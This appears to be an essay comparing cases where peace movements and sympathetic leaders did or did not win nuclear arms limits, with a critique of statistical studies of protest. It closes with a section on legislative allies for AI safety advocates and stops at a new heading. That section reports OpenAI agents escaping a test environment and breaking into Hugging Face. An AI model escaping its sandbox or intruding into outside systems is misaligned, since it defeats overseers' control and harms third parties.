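In the freeze campaign, protesters and officeholders acted at the same time, so its history alone can't show how much each contributed. Cases where one was missing may help. The table sorts six cases by whether the leader had made nuclear limits a personal aim and whether a large movement was demanding them.

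| | Large movement | Little or no mass movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader favoured limits** | United States and Soviet Union, 1963: ban on all but underground tests<br>New Zealand, 1984–87: nuclear-free law | United States, 1977–80: SALT II signed but never ratified<br>United States, 2009–10: New START ratified, with a modernisation programme alongside it |
| **Leader did not** | Britain and West Germany, 1983: missiles deployed | United States, 1972: SALT I and the treaty limiting missile defences (a rough fit) |

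### Kennedy, Khrushchev and a magazine editor

The campaign against nuclear testing grew out of fear of fallout. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) recounts that an American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, and that by 1959 strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in October 1958, and late the next year 77 percent of Americans wanted the halt to continue. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961, and the United States and Britain soon followed.

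Norman Cousins edited the magazine *Saturday Review* and co-chaired SANE, the largest American group opposed to nuclear testing. Late in 1962 Pope John XXIII asked him to see Khrushchev on behalf of the Vatican. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Cousins went to Kennedy first and offered to carry a message. Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the president wanted a test ban. Khrushchev received Cousins in December and five days later sent Kennedy a long letter entirely about testing.

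The talks then stalled over inspections. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three a year because he thought Kennedy would settle for that, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. In April 1963 Cousins spent six hours at Khrushchev's country retreat arguing that the two governments had misunderstood each other. Khrushchev eventually accepted this but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then proposed that Kennedy give a speech breaking with the language of the Cold War, and Kennedy's speechwriter drew on Cousins's draft for the address at American University on 10 June. In it, Kennedy called for a fresh start on a test ban and halted American tests in the atmosphere for as long as other countries did the same. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office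 of the Historian.

Much of this story comes from Cousins's own memoir. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also recorded Cousins's account of the December trip, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. In Rusk's version, a Soviet official named Zhukov made the remarks about testing and told Cousins that "the Chairman has to have some results for his policy" of seeking agreement with the West. If that is accurate, Khrushchev was looking for a deal before Cousins arrived. Pietrobon (2016) thinks historians have overlooked Cousins but grants that he played "only a small part".

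Kennedy was also hearing from the Senate, where 34 members proposed a resolution at the end of May urging a partial ban. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, traces the public exchange between the leaders to that resolution. However, Wittner quotes Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger as saying that the State Department would never have proposed the American University speech if left to itself. Cousins seems to have affected the timing and tone of the approach more than the decision to seek a treaty. He could do so because he led a large movement and was also the sort of person presidents invited to the White House.

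The treaty was narrower than the one the movement wanted. On 15 July Khrushchev told Harriman that he would permit no inspections, withdrawing his earlier offer of two or three. The United States would not ban underground tests without inspections, so the three governments banned tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Their foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

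Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the test ban treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had objections. He set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins directed largely from behind the scenes. In a White House recording of 7 August, described in the Miller Center's *Meetings*, Kennedy thanks the committee for helping to sway public opinion. He also made promises to the treaty's opponents. According to a news report from that month in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the Defense Department sent congressional leaders plans for a "vigorous" programme of underground testing and for staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

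In the five years after the treaty, the United States carried out more tests than in the previous five, some of them fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who called the treaty an ecological blessing but "an arms-control disaster". The National Security Archive similarly praises the treaty for benefiting public health but notes that it made underground testing routine.

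### How the protest faded

American protest collapsed quickly. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded when only 25 came in the spring of 1964. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965.

The treaty probably caused some of this. It stopped the fallout that people could picture in their children's milk but left the missiles, which they never saw. Boyer thinks arms control negotiations gave the appearance of progress even while the arsenals grew. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that movements regularly decline once governments appear able to manage a problem, even if it isn't solved, because supporters no longer see enough reason to march.

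But the treaty was only one cause of the decline, which came later outside the United States. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored (2013)* reports that about 200,000 people joined the antinuclear Easter marches in the spring of 1962 and half a million in 1964, the year after the treaty. According to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, the Vietnam War then drew some activists away, and others were worn out after a decade of campaigning. Boyer adds that the public had begun to associate the atom with cheap electricity.

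### New Zealand closes its ports

New Zealand's antinuclear movement began in response to French nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1973 a Labour government sent a frigate into the test zone with a cabinet minister aboard, according to NZHistory's *Nuclear-Free New Zealand and the Rainbow Warrior*. By the early 1980s campaigners had turned to visits by American warships, which might be carrying nuclear weapons. They persuaded one district after another to declare itself nuclear-free, and by 1988, 72 percent of the population lived in such districts, according to Te Papa, the national museum.

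Labour won the July 1984 election under David Lange and owed much of its victory to the antinuclear vote, according to Te Papa. In February 1985 Lange's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan. The next year Washington suspended its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the two countries' defence alliance with Australia. Lange said that if New Zealand lost the alliance because of his policy, this was a "price we are prepared to pay", according to NZHistory's *New Zealand becomes nuclear free*. In June 1987 parliament wrote the policy into law, banning nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships. The US Congress responded with the largely symbolic Broomfield Act, which downgraded New Zealand from "ally" to "friend".

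New Zealand is the clearest success of the six. The movement got nearly everything it had asked for, and the law survived later governments. Protest also continued while Lange was in office. There were 350 local peace groups in 1986, by the Disarmament and Security Centre's count. In 1989, 52 percent of New Zealanders said they would rather break defence ties than admit nuclear-armed ships.

It is harder to say how much Lange himself mattered. Robie (2017), a journalist who covered the movement, describes an "army of peace campaigners" forcing him to act. Most parties held similar antinuclear positions by 1984, so another Labour leader would have faced the same voters with the same promise. Lange did hold to the policy when Washington penalized New Zealand for it, which a more timid prime minister might not have done. But his task was far easier than Kennedy's, because New Zealand had no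 nuclear weapons to give up and did not need Moscow's agreement.

### Carter and Obama

Jimmy Carter came to office when few Americans were thinking about nuclear war. In 1976 the journalist Peter Ognibene, whom Boyer quotes, wrote that a politician who talked about the danger the way Kennedy had would seem an anachronism. In his inaugural address the following January, Carter named "the elimination of all nuclear weapons from this Earth" as the country's ultimate goal.

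Carter wanted a ban on all nuclear tests but never got one. In March 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defence secretary that a ban was not in the country's interest, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). The weapons laboratories also opposed one. In June 1979 Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty and approved development of the MX missile. He withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

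Peace groups were reviving by then, but no mass movement defended SALT II, and its high ceilings would have made it a poor cause for one. The limits Carter had negotiated without a movement had more effect after he lost office, because Reagan conditionally promised not to undercut the treaty. Reagan made that promise when the freeze campaign was near its height, and the campaign helped to preserve the limits without having the president's support.

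Barack Obama did better. In Prague on 5 April 2009, he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, but warned that this might not happen in his lifetime and said the country would keep an effective arsenal as long as such weapons existed. A year later, he and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and remained in force until February 2026.

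Obama had a Democratic majority in the Senate but needed some Republican votes to reach the two-thirds required to approve the New START treaty. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who led the Republicans on the issue, demanded more money for the nuclear weapons complex. The administration promised about $85 billion for it over ten years and committed to modernising the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. In December 2010 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, but Kyl voted against it. By 2015, official estimates put the cost of American nuclear forces at nearly $350 billion over the next decade.

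There was very little protest against this. Meyer mentions three activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, who cut through the fences of the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee in 2012 and painted graffiti before their arrest. Their act was brave, but it didn't threaten anyone's seat in Congress. In the 1980s, Congress had halved Reagan's MX force. The comparison is imperfect, because the movement was only one reason for that cut and Obama was replacing ageing weapons instead of adding a new class of them. But it suggests that public opposition can matter more to a weapons budget than the president's wishes.

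Obama also wanted the Senate to approve the comprehensive test ban treaty it had rejected in 1999. Wittner hoped the treaty might return to the Senate in Obama's second term. Obama never resubmitted it because he had no prospect of getting the two-thirds vote it needed.

### Britain and West Germany in 1983

The European movements of the early 1980s had the mass support that Carter and Obama lacked, but they faced governments that had decided to accept the missiles. Two of these governments also won new mandates in 1983. Helmut Kohl's coalition won the West German election in March, and Margaret Thatcher won a majority of 144 seats in June against a Labour Party that had promised to refuse cruise missiles and give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

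The first cruise missiles reached the Greenham Common air base in England on 14 November. Eight days later the West German parliament approved the Pershing IIs by 286 votes to 226, and the first deliveries followed the next day. The Social Democrats, who had been out of office for a year, voted against the missiles, although their own former chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had helped bring about NATO's decision to station them. This fits the research, mentioned earlier, that found left-wing parties more willing to support movements when the parties were in opposition than when they were in government.

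Both movements had plenty of elite allies, but those allies were in opposition. A sympathetic opposition party can give campaigners speeches and parliamentary time, but it can't cancel a deployment until it wins an election. Thatcher's victory meant that she had no electoral reason to give way, though it does not prove that most voters wanted the missiles, because people also voted on the economy and the Falklands War.

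The British movement did not shrink as quickly after its defeat as the American one had after its success in 1963. The missiles were still there, so people still had a reason to join. The national membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament reached 100,000 by early 1985, according to the Wilson Center, more than a year after the missiles arrived.

The INF Treaty eventually removed the missiles. Neither Kohl nor Thatcher had changed sides, so the campaigners got their result through leaders in two other countries. As of 1983, the movement had no sympathetic leader and had failed. By 1988 it belongs with New Zealand's as a movement that succeeded with a sympathetic leader, provided that Reagan and Gorbachev count as its leaders.

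### Is an ally necessary, or enough?

A sympathetic leader was not enough in these cases. Carter was more personally committed to disarmament than most presidents, but he left office without a ratified arms control treaty. Obama got one only by agreeing to new weapons. Even with a movement, Kennedy had to allow underground tests to continue to get his treaty.

Whether a movement needs a sympathetic leader depends on how long it waits and what counts as sympathetic. The British and West German movements got nothing they had asked for while hostile governments made the decision. But Richard Nixon's agreements of 1972 suggest that a government can accept limits without clearly having either a sympathetic leader or a mass movement. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and the accompanying treaty restricted each side to two missile defence systems. Nixon favoured limits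 in the sense that he wanted these agreements, but he had not come to office as an advocate of disarmament, and in 1969 he was asking Congress for a missile defence system. The campaign against that system drew nothing like the crowds of 1982. Boyer describes the debate as confined mostly to strategists, columnists and a small band of arms control specialists, while Meyer gives the campaign more credit, since a treaty strictly limiting such systems did follow.

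The two cases with both a movement and a sympathetic leader seem to have gone best, as we would expect if the combination matters. In each, the movement made nuclear weapons an issue politicians could gain from, and a leader then took the opportunity and accepted some risk. Kennedy's treaty also passed the Senate by a much wider margin than Obama's.

That ranking depends on how success is measured, however. The 1963 treaty removed no warheads, while New START lowered the limit on deployed ones, so a ranking by weapons would place Obama, who had no mass movement, above Kennedy, who had one. The 1963 treaty did more to reduce fallout, the harm that had brought most people into the campaign.

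### What the table leaves out

These cases are famous because of how they ended, and choosing cases that way exaggerates the importance of whatever the successes have in common. Kennedy was already president and the movement was already large in 1961 and 1962, when the testing moratorium collapsed, the United States resumed testing in the atmosphere, and negotiations made no progress. Counting those two years as a separate case would add a clear failure to the most promising combination, a sympathetic leader with a large movement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came between that failure and the 1963 test ban treaty, and it frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev.

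Soviet behaviour is an even bigger problem. Moscow was ready for an agreement in 1963, in 1972 and, as Russia, in 2010, and each time a treaty took effect. It invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and in 1983 it walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe. Moscow's willingness therefore matches the outcomes of the five cases that involved it better than either of the table's conditions does. The movement won most completely in New Zealand, which needed no agreement from Moscow.

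Khrushchev had reasons for that willingness besides pressure from Western campaigners. In a cable from Moscow on 18 July 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, Harriman reported that Khrushchev's main concern was his quarrel with China. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the test ban so that China would be alone in refusing. This was a negotiator's theory, formed after three days of talks, but it explains why Khrushchev settled for a partial ban in July, which Cousins's visits can't explain. The movement may still have helped him indirectly, because a treaty could embarrass China only if people around the world cared about testing.

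The table also wrongly treats the leader and the movement as separate causes. Cousins helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate in 1956, to make ending nuclear tests a major issue, so the movement had already lobbied Kennedy's party by the time he ran for president. Lange led a party that stood to gain from antinuclear votes. In his history of the freeze, Wittner goes further and calls Gorbachev "a movement convert", although the evidence from Moscow shows that Gorbachev was looking for such ideas before most campaigners reached him. If movements helped make these leaders sympathetic, the table gives movements too little credit when it attributes the results to the leaders. Carter's case counts against this argument, because he called for abolition when the movement was weak.

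Influence also ran from leaders to movements. In 1961 Kennedy went on television to urge Americans to prepare for nuclear attack, and his administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet, which must have frightened many people who later wanted a test ban. In 1963 he organised some of them into a committee to lobby for his treaty. Meyer argues that experts and politicians who are losing an argument inside government often turn to the public for help, so a split among people in power can produce both a sympathetic leader and a movement. In that case neither explains the other, and six cases are far too few to separate their effects.

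## What do statistical studies say about whether movements need allies?

Researchers can't separate a leader's influence from a movement's using a handful of famous cases, so some have studied larger sets of years, periods or countries. They mostly find that protest rarely changes policy by itself, but they disagree about how allies help. The best-known study found no sign that peace protest changed American policy, even when it had allies. That result depends heavily on how the study measured allies and policy.

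### Three models

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, sets out three ways a movement might change policy. In the direct-effect model, protest changes policy by itself. In the indirect-effect model, protest first wins over politicians or the public, who then bring about the change. In the joint-effect model, protest changes policy only when the movement also has political allies, favourable public opinion or both.

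The indirect and joint models both involve allies but imply different strategies. If the effect is indirect, a movement needs protest mainly to create allies and can shrink once those allies are acting. If the effect is joint, protest has to last until the decision, because allies can do little without it. Edward Kennedy came to support the freeze after people kept asking him about it at public meetings, which looks like the first step of an indirect effect. The 1963 test ban looks more like a joint effect.

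Each model also needs a different test. To test for a direct effect, a researcher checks whether policy changes after years with a lot of protest. To test for an indirect effect, the researcher checks whether movements gain allies after protest, and whether policy changes after they do. To test for a joint effect, the researcher multiplies protest by a measure of allies and checks whether the product, which is zero if either is missing, predicts policy change.

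Giugni expected environmental movements to have the easiest task and peace movements the hardest, because foreign policy depends on other countries and defence affects what governments see as their core interests.

### Twenty years of American protest

Giugni tested the models on the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995. By "antinuclear" he means opposed to nuclear power, so the freeze campaign counts as part of the peace movement. He counted the protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times. He measured allies by the Democratic share of seats in Congress and by the number of supportive public statements the newspaper reported from politicians and officials.

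He measured policy by defence's share of federal spending, two indicators of environmental spending, nuclear power's share of electricity output, and the number of reactor construction permits. He then tested whether protest, allies or public opinion in one year were associated with a change in policy the next. Most tests had about twenty yearly observations, and some of those that used polls had sixteen.

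His coefficients run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Peace protest went with more supportive statements the next year (0.45), perhaps because politicians took up the subject in election campaigns, as they did in 1984. However, nothing he tried was reliably followed by lower defence spending:

| Measured in one year | Relation to the next year's change in defence spending |
|---|---|
| Peace protest | 0.45* |
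| Democratic share of Congress | -0.25 |
| Supportive statements | 0.09 |
| Share of the public saying defence spending was too high | -0.33 |
| Protest × Democratic share | 0.45* |
| Protest × statements | 0.32 |
| Protest × public opinion | 0.35 |
| Protest × Democratic share × public opinion | 0.35 |
| Protest × statements × public opinion | 0.29 |

\* Statistically significant at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard that Giugni adopted because he had so few years.

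In both significant results, more protest went with faster growth in defence spending, the opposite of what the movement wanted. The most likely explanation is that Reagan's build-up both raised spending and drew many people into the freeze campaign.

Giugni did not control for anything of this kind. He argues that leaving out controls gave movements their best chance of showing an effect, because controls usually weaken a relationship. The peace movement may be an exception, because if the build-up was increasing both protest and spending, it could have hidden any effect the protest had in restraining spending.

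The result for protest combined with Democratic seats is almost no evidence about the value of allies, although it seems to suggest that they were useless or worse. The Democratic share of Congress stayed between 47 and 66 percent, while the number of peace protests ranged from 0 to 71 a year, so their product rises and falls almost exactly as protest does. Multiplying protest by the Democratic share changes the coefficient by at most 0.04 on all five policy measures.

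A larger Democratic share was also associated with more reactor permits (0.67, the strongest relation in the study), as was greater public opposition to new reactors (0.62). Opposition is unlikely to have led the authorities to permit more reactors, so these results probably reflect other changes during the same years.

The evidence for a joint effect comes from the other two movements. Environmental protest combined with supportive statements preceded growth in the Environmental Protection Agency's share of the budget (0.48), and adding favourable opinion raised the figure to 0.66. But the figure was 0.37 for statements alone and 0.02 for protest alone, so the allies may account for most of the effect. Giugni tested the product of protest and statements without also including each separately, which he admits can bias the result.

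Protest combined with public opposition to nuclear power preceded slower growth in nuclear output (-0.49). The slowdown came suspiciously soon, since reactors take years to build. A 2009 follow-up by the same researcher and a co-author allowed five years for nuclear policy to change.

Six of the 25 joint-effect results are significant at the 10 percent level, where chance alone would produce two or three. With so few years of data, the tests would also miss many real effects. For example, a coefficient of 0.37 wasn't significant, while one of 0.44 was. So the study can't rule out that peace protest had a moderate effect on spending.

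Giugni also tested the effects of campaign money from sympathetic groups and the size of movement organisations' membership. Neither had a detectable effect on policy, alone or combined with allies. Larger membership was associated with more supportive statements for all three movements, so politicians seem to respond to an organised public at least by talking about its concerns.

### What defence spending leaves out

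Defence's share of the budget is a poor measure of whether the freeze campaign got what it wanted. The INF Treaty eliminated missiles that the United States had already built, so it had little effect on annual spending. Strategic forces took only a small part of the military budget, so even halving the MX force would be hard to detect in the total.

Giugni acknowledges that spending is a less direct measure for the peace movement than for the ecology movement. He also notes that a movement's members can see a lack of change as a success. If protest had kept a large spending increase from being even larger, his test would still have recorded an increase.

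His measure of protest has a similar problem. He counted events regardless of their size or how much they alarmed the government, so the huge New York rally of June 1982 counts the same as a small blockade.

### Thirty periods in three countries

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, applied another method to data from the United States, Italy and Switzerland. The data come from an earlier book by Giugni, who identified protests using one major newspaper in each country, according to the University of Geneva's *Social Protest and Policy Change*.

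The researchers picked thirty periods in which a movement's protest was clearly above or below its average. For each period they recorded, as yes or no, whether protest was strong, whether public opinion was favourable, whether the movement had strong allies in parliament, and whether policy then moved the movement's way, within about two years for defence and the environment or five for nuclear power. They used qualitative comparative analysis to find the simplest combinations of answers that went with policy change. This avoids fitting an average to a few observations, but it makes the results depend on where the researchers draw the line between yes and no.

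They drew two sets of lines, one for comparing movements and another for comparing countries. Their figures for the American peace movement show how much this matters:

| Period | Protest | Public saying defence spending was too high | Favourable opinion? (comparing movements / countries) | Democratic share of Congress | Allies? (both comparisons) | Policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–78 | Weak | 30% | No / no | 66% | Yes | Yes |
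| 1981–83 | Strong | 31% | No / no | 57% | No | No |
| 1987–89 | Weak | 45% | Yes / no | 59% | No | Yes |
| 1990–91 | Strong | 43% | Yes / no | 60% | No | No |
| 1992–93 | Weak | 44% | Yes / no | 60% | No | Yes |

Read literally, the rows for 1981–83 and 1987–89 suggest that the American peace movement had more success when it protested less. The same pattern appears across all three countries, where policy changed after one of the six periods of strong peace protest and after five of the seven periods of weak protest.

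More plausibly, people protest most when governments are arming, which is also when spending is least likely to fall. The test also looks for change within two years, but the INF Treaty came more than five years after the New York rally of June 1982. If the marches of 1982 helped bring about a change in 1987, the test would link that change to a period of weak protest. Defence spending also fell after 1989 because the Cold War was ending.

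The treatment of allies is even harder to defend. Giugni and Yamasaki multiply a party's share of seats by the effective number of parties to compare countries with two large parties and countries with several. In the United States, this doubles the Democratic share. With their cutoffs of 127 and 121, Democrats counted as strong allies only if they held about 64 percent of the seats in one comparison and about 61 percent in the other.

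By that standard, the freeze campaign had no strong allies from 1981 to 1983, although the House passed its resolution in 1983. Mark Hatfield, its earliest supporter in the Senate, doesn't count as an ally because he was a Republican. Public opinion counts as unfavourable because only 31 percent of Americans said defence spending was too high, even though the freeze had won almost everywhere it was on the ballot in 1982.

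Correcting these answers wouldn't necessarily support the joint-effect model. The campaign would be evidence against the model if it had strong protest, allies and favourable opinion while defence spending kept rising. But it would be one of the model's better cases if the early opening of strategic arms talks counts as a policy change.

The cutoff for favourable public opinion also affects how the period from 1987 to 1989 is classified. Opinion in that period counts as favourable in the comparison of movements, where the cutoff is 40 percent, but unfavourable in the comparison of countries, where it is 48 percent. In the comparison of countries, the period therefore matches the American movement against nuclear power in 1980–82 on protest, opinion and allies, and that movement saw no policy change. Giugni and Yamasaki treated this combination as contradictory and left it out of the solution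 for the United States.

Their main conclusion is that protest never brought about change without help from allies or public opinion. But their comparison of movements contains two exceptions. In Switzerland in 1985–86 and the United States in 1987–90, the ecology movement had strong protest, no strong allies and unfavourable public opinion, yet policy changed in its favour. Opinion counts as favourable in these cases only under the lower cutoffs used in the comparison of countries.

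The Italian result, which fits the joint-effect model best, rests on a small difference. Italian environmentalists had no strong allies in 1980–83, when the index was 120, but gained them in 1984–88, when it was 122. Yet the Communists, whose seats Giugni and Yamasaki used to measure allies there, had fallen from 30 to 27 percent of parliament. The index rose because seats in parliament were spread over more parties.

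In the earlier regressions, the model had worked best in the United States and worst in Italy. The new study had Italian polls that the old one lacked, but the reversal still makes the ranking of countries hard to trust. Giugni and Yamasaki concede that slight changes in measurement can alter such results. They also set the cutoff for allies differently in different countries, partly to reduce the number of contradictory cases.

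A few of their findings are less fragile. The American movement against nuclear power in 1977–79 had strong protest, allies and favourable opinion in both comparisons but didn't get the change it wanted, so the combination doesn't guarantee success. Strong protest preceded every environmental policy change in the data, which fits Giugni's expectation that environmental movements have the easiest task.

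Public opinion favoured the antinuclear movement in both cases where it succeeded. In Italy, most of the major parties turned against nuclear power soon after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and a referendum the next year led to a moratorium. The movement gained these allies within months and without an election, so counting parliamentary seats could not reveal the change.

### Eighteen nuclear power programmes

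Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* uses a better measure of success, the share of a country's intended nuclear programme that never went ahead or had to shut down. It compares movements against nuclear power in eighteen industrial democracies before Chernobyl, where that share ranged from 0 percent in France to 100 percent in Denmark.

He rejects nuclear output as a measure because it doesn't reflect what a government had planned. Switzerland got 37 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and Canada only 12 percent, but the Swiss movement had stopped many more planned reactors.

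Kolb also leaves out whether the left or the right was in power. He argues that parties tended to support nuclear energy in government and become more critical of it in opposition, whatever their ideology. If that's right, a party's share of seats is a poor measure of its usefulness as an ally. Kolb instead scores political division over nuclear power, from 0 for near-consensus to 3 where at least one major party actively opposed new reactors or wanted to abandon nuclear energy.

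Among the main political factors, this division was most strongly related to success (0.63, on a scale where 1 means the countries rank in the same order on both measures). Public hostility to nuclear power came next, at 0.57. The correlation for movement strength was only 0.34, which Kolb treats as insignificant, although it would have passed Giugni's 10 percent test.

France and the Netherlands illustrate the pattern. The French movement received the top score for strength, but French parties largely agreed on nuclear power. In 1981 a new government cancelled the reactors planned at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance had been persistent, but Kolb does not credit protest with any reduction in the national programme. The Dutch movement was much weaker, but leading Dutch politicians were deeply divided, and 60 percent of the planned programme never went ahead.

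To compare the indirect and joint models, Kolb multiplied the strength of each movement by the degree of political division. If strength and division reinforce each other, the product should predict success better than division alone. It did worse, at 0.52, so he prefers the indirect model, in which protest helps divide politicians and their division stops reactors.

The German case supports this order of events. After the first large clashes at the Brokdorf site in 1976, state branches of both governing parties began to adopt antinuclear positions. The authorities issued no construction licences for nuclear power plants from July 1977 to July 1982.

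In Ireland even an ally in opposition seems to have helped. In May 1980 the main opposition party, Fine Gael, said it was no longer committed to nuclear power, and the energy minister postponed the planned plant the same month. Opposition allies in Britain and West Germany could not stop the missiles in 1983, but a government can give up an unbuilt power station much more easily than a weapon it has promised to NATO.

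Kolb's sample of eighteen countries is still very small. He also gives each country a single score for a period of more than a decade, which cannot show whether protest or political division came first. He accepts that only research that tracks countries over time could establish this.

He also scored the divisions himself from histories of the conflicts, and his top score nearly describes the outcome. In Spain, for example, the Socialists opposed nuclear expansion, won the 1982 election and suspended five plants under construction. Their opposition explains the suspension, but almost any party that wins office promising to stop reactors will stop some.

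His results also apply poorly to nuclear weapons. A government can cancel a power station without asking another country to do the same, whereas most of the freeze depended on Soviet agreement. Neither Kolb nor Giugni measures the influence of one unusual leader, so their figures can't show how much Reagan or Gorbachev mattered.

The idea of a joint effect is older than these studies. The sociologist Edwin Amenta and colleagues developed political mediation theory while studying the Townsend movement, which campaigned over old-age policy in the United States in the 1930s and 1940s. In Kolb's summary of the theory, even a strong movement fails when political conditions are against it. Giugni and Yamasaki note that Amenta's team also used qualitative comparative analysis to find out in which American states the movement succeeded.

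Unlike the other studies, a comparison of states holds the president, Congress and the national economy constant, so none of these can easily explain why the movement did better in one state than in another. Researchers can't use that design for nuclear weapons, because the federal government decides whether to build them.

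## Which legislators could be allies for AI safety advocates?

By December 2026, members of Congress had introduced bills for nearly everything AI safety advocates want, from outside audits to a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most mental work). Congress had passed none of them. California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, but the sponsors in California and New York had first proposed stronger bills.

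The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Donald Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). If he vetoed a safety bill, overriding him would take every Democrat plus about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Advocates therefore need Republican allies, and they have few. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January will also lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

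### Ninety-nine senators

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure restricting state AI laws from a budget bill. The measure began as a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Its supporters then cut it to five years and applied it only to states seeking federal broadband grants. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that many opponents worried about child safety and copyright, which have little to do with losing control of AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the measure, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. He and its other supporters later tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill but failed again, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

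These two defeats have helped AI safety advocates more than anything else Congress has done so far, because they left the states free to legislate. Legislators can block something together without agreeing on why. Charles Bennett and Sam Nunn opposed a large MX force for their own reasons, and the freeze campaign benefited. But such a coalition can't be counted on to pass a new law, because its members may want different laws or none.

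### Hawley and Blumenthal

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have sponsored bills on both child safety and advanced AI. Their GUARD Act would bar children from companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or therapy. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill and then approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). They introduced their bill on advanced AI in September 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. A year later, the two senators were still asking for a vote on it.

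The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very expensive systems reach. The Department of Energy would test them for deception, loss of control and the risk of hostile governments using them as weapons. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a system learns in training). Those who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also draw up options for preventing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

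The bill would give the government much more information than control. It would ban a company from releasing a system if the company refused to take part in testing, but not if the system did badly in the tests. The ban also covers only release outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, running mainly on an internal research model, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. The bill would have let the government demand access to that model but not stop OpenAI from using it internally. The bill also provides no money for the testing.

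Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in on 9 September, as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He accused the company of letting the tests continue after it knew its agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that the outside assessment he cited had not established when OpenAI learned of the misbehavior.

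Hawley also invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. The other Republicans at the hearing mostly talked about competing with China. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. That is politically risky for a Republican senator, although he doesn't face voters again until 2030.

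Hawley's beliefs overlap only partly with those of AI safety advocates. He has supported regulation since long before the break-in, and he and Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023. But at the hearing he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wants companies to pay for the damage their products do. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, are sponsoring a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

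Liability could make companies more careful, and people can support it without agreeing that AI might cause extinction. But Hawley rejects any antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together, because he regards their cooperation as collusion. Companies that agreed to slow down together might need such an exemption. Advocates who want a coordinated pause could therefore find that Hawley supports them on liability but opposes the pause.

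Blumenthal risks less than Hawley, because most of his party already favours regulation. He is also more willing to press for binding rules. When the White House announced that AI companies had signed a "morally binding" safety pledge, he replied that they could stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Neither senator was on the ballot in November. In January Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship to a Democrat, and with it his control over hearings. Blumenthal will be in the majority, but he'll still need Hawley to win over other Republicans, which Hawley has not yet done.

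### Sanders and a ban

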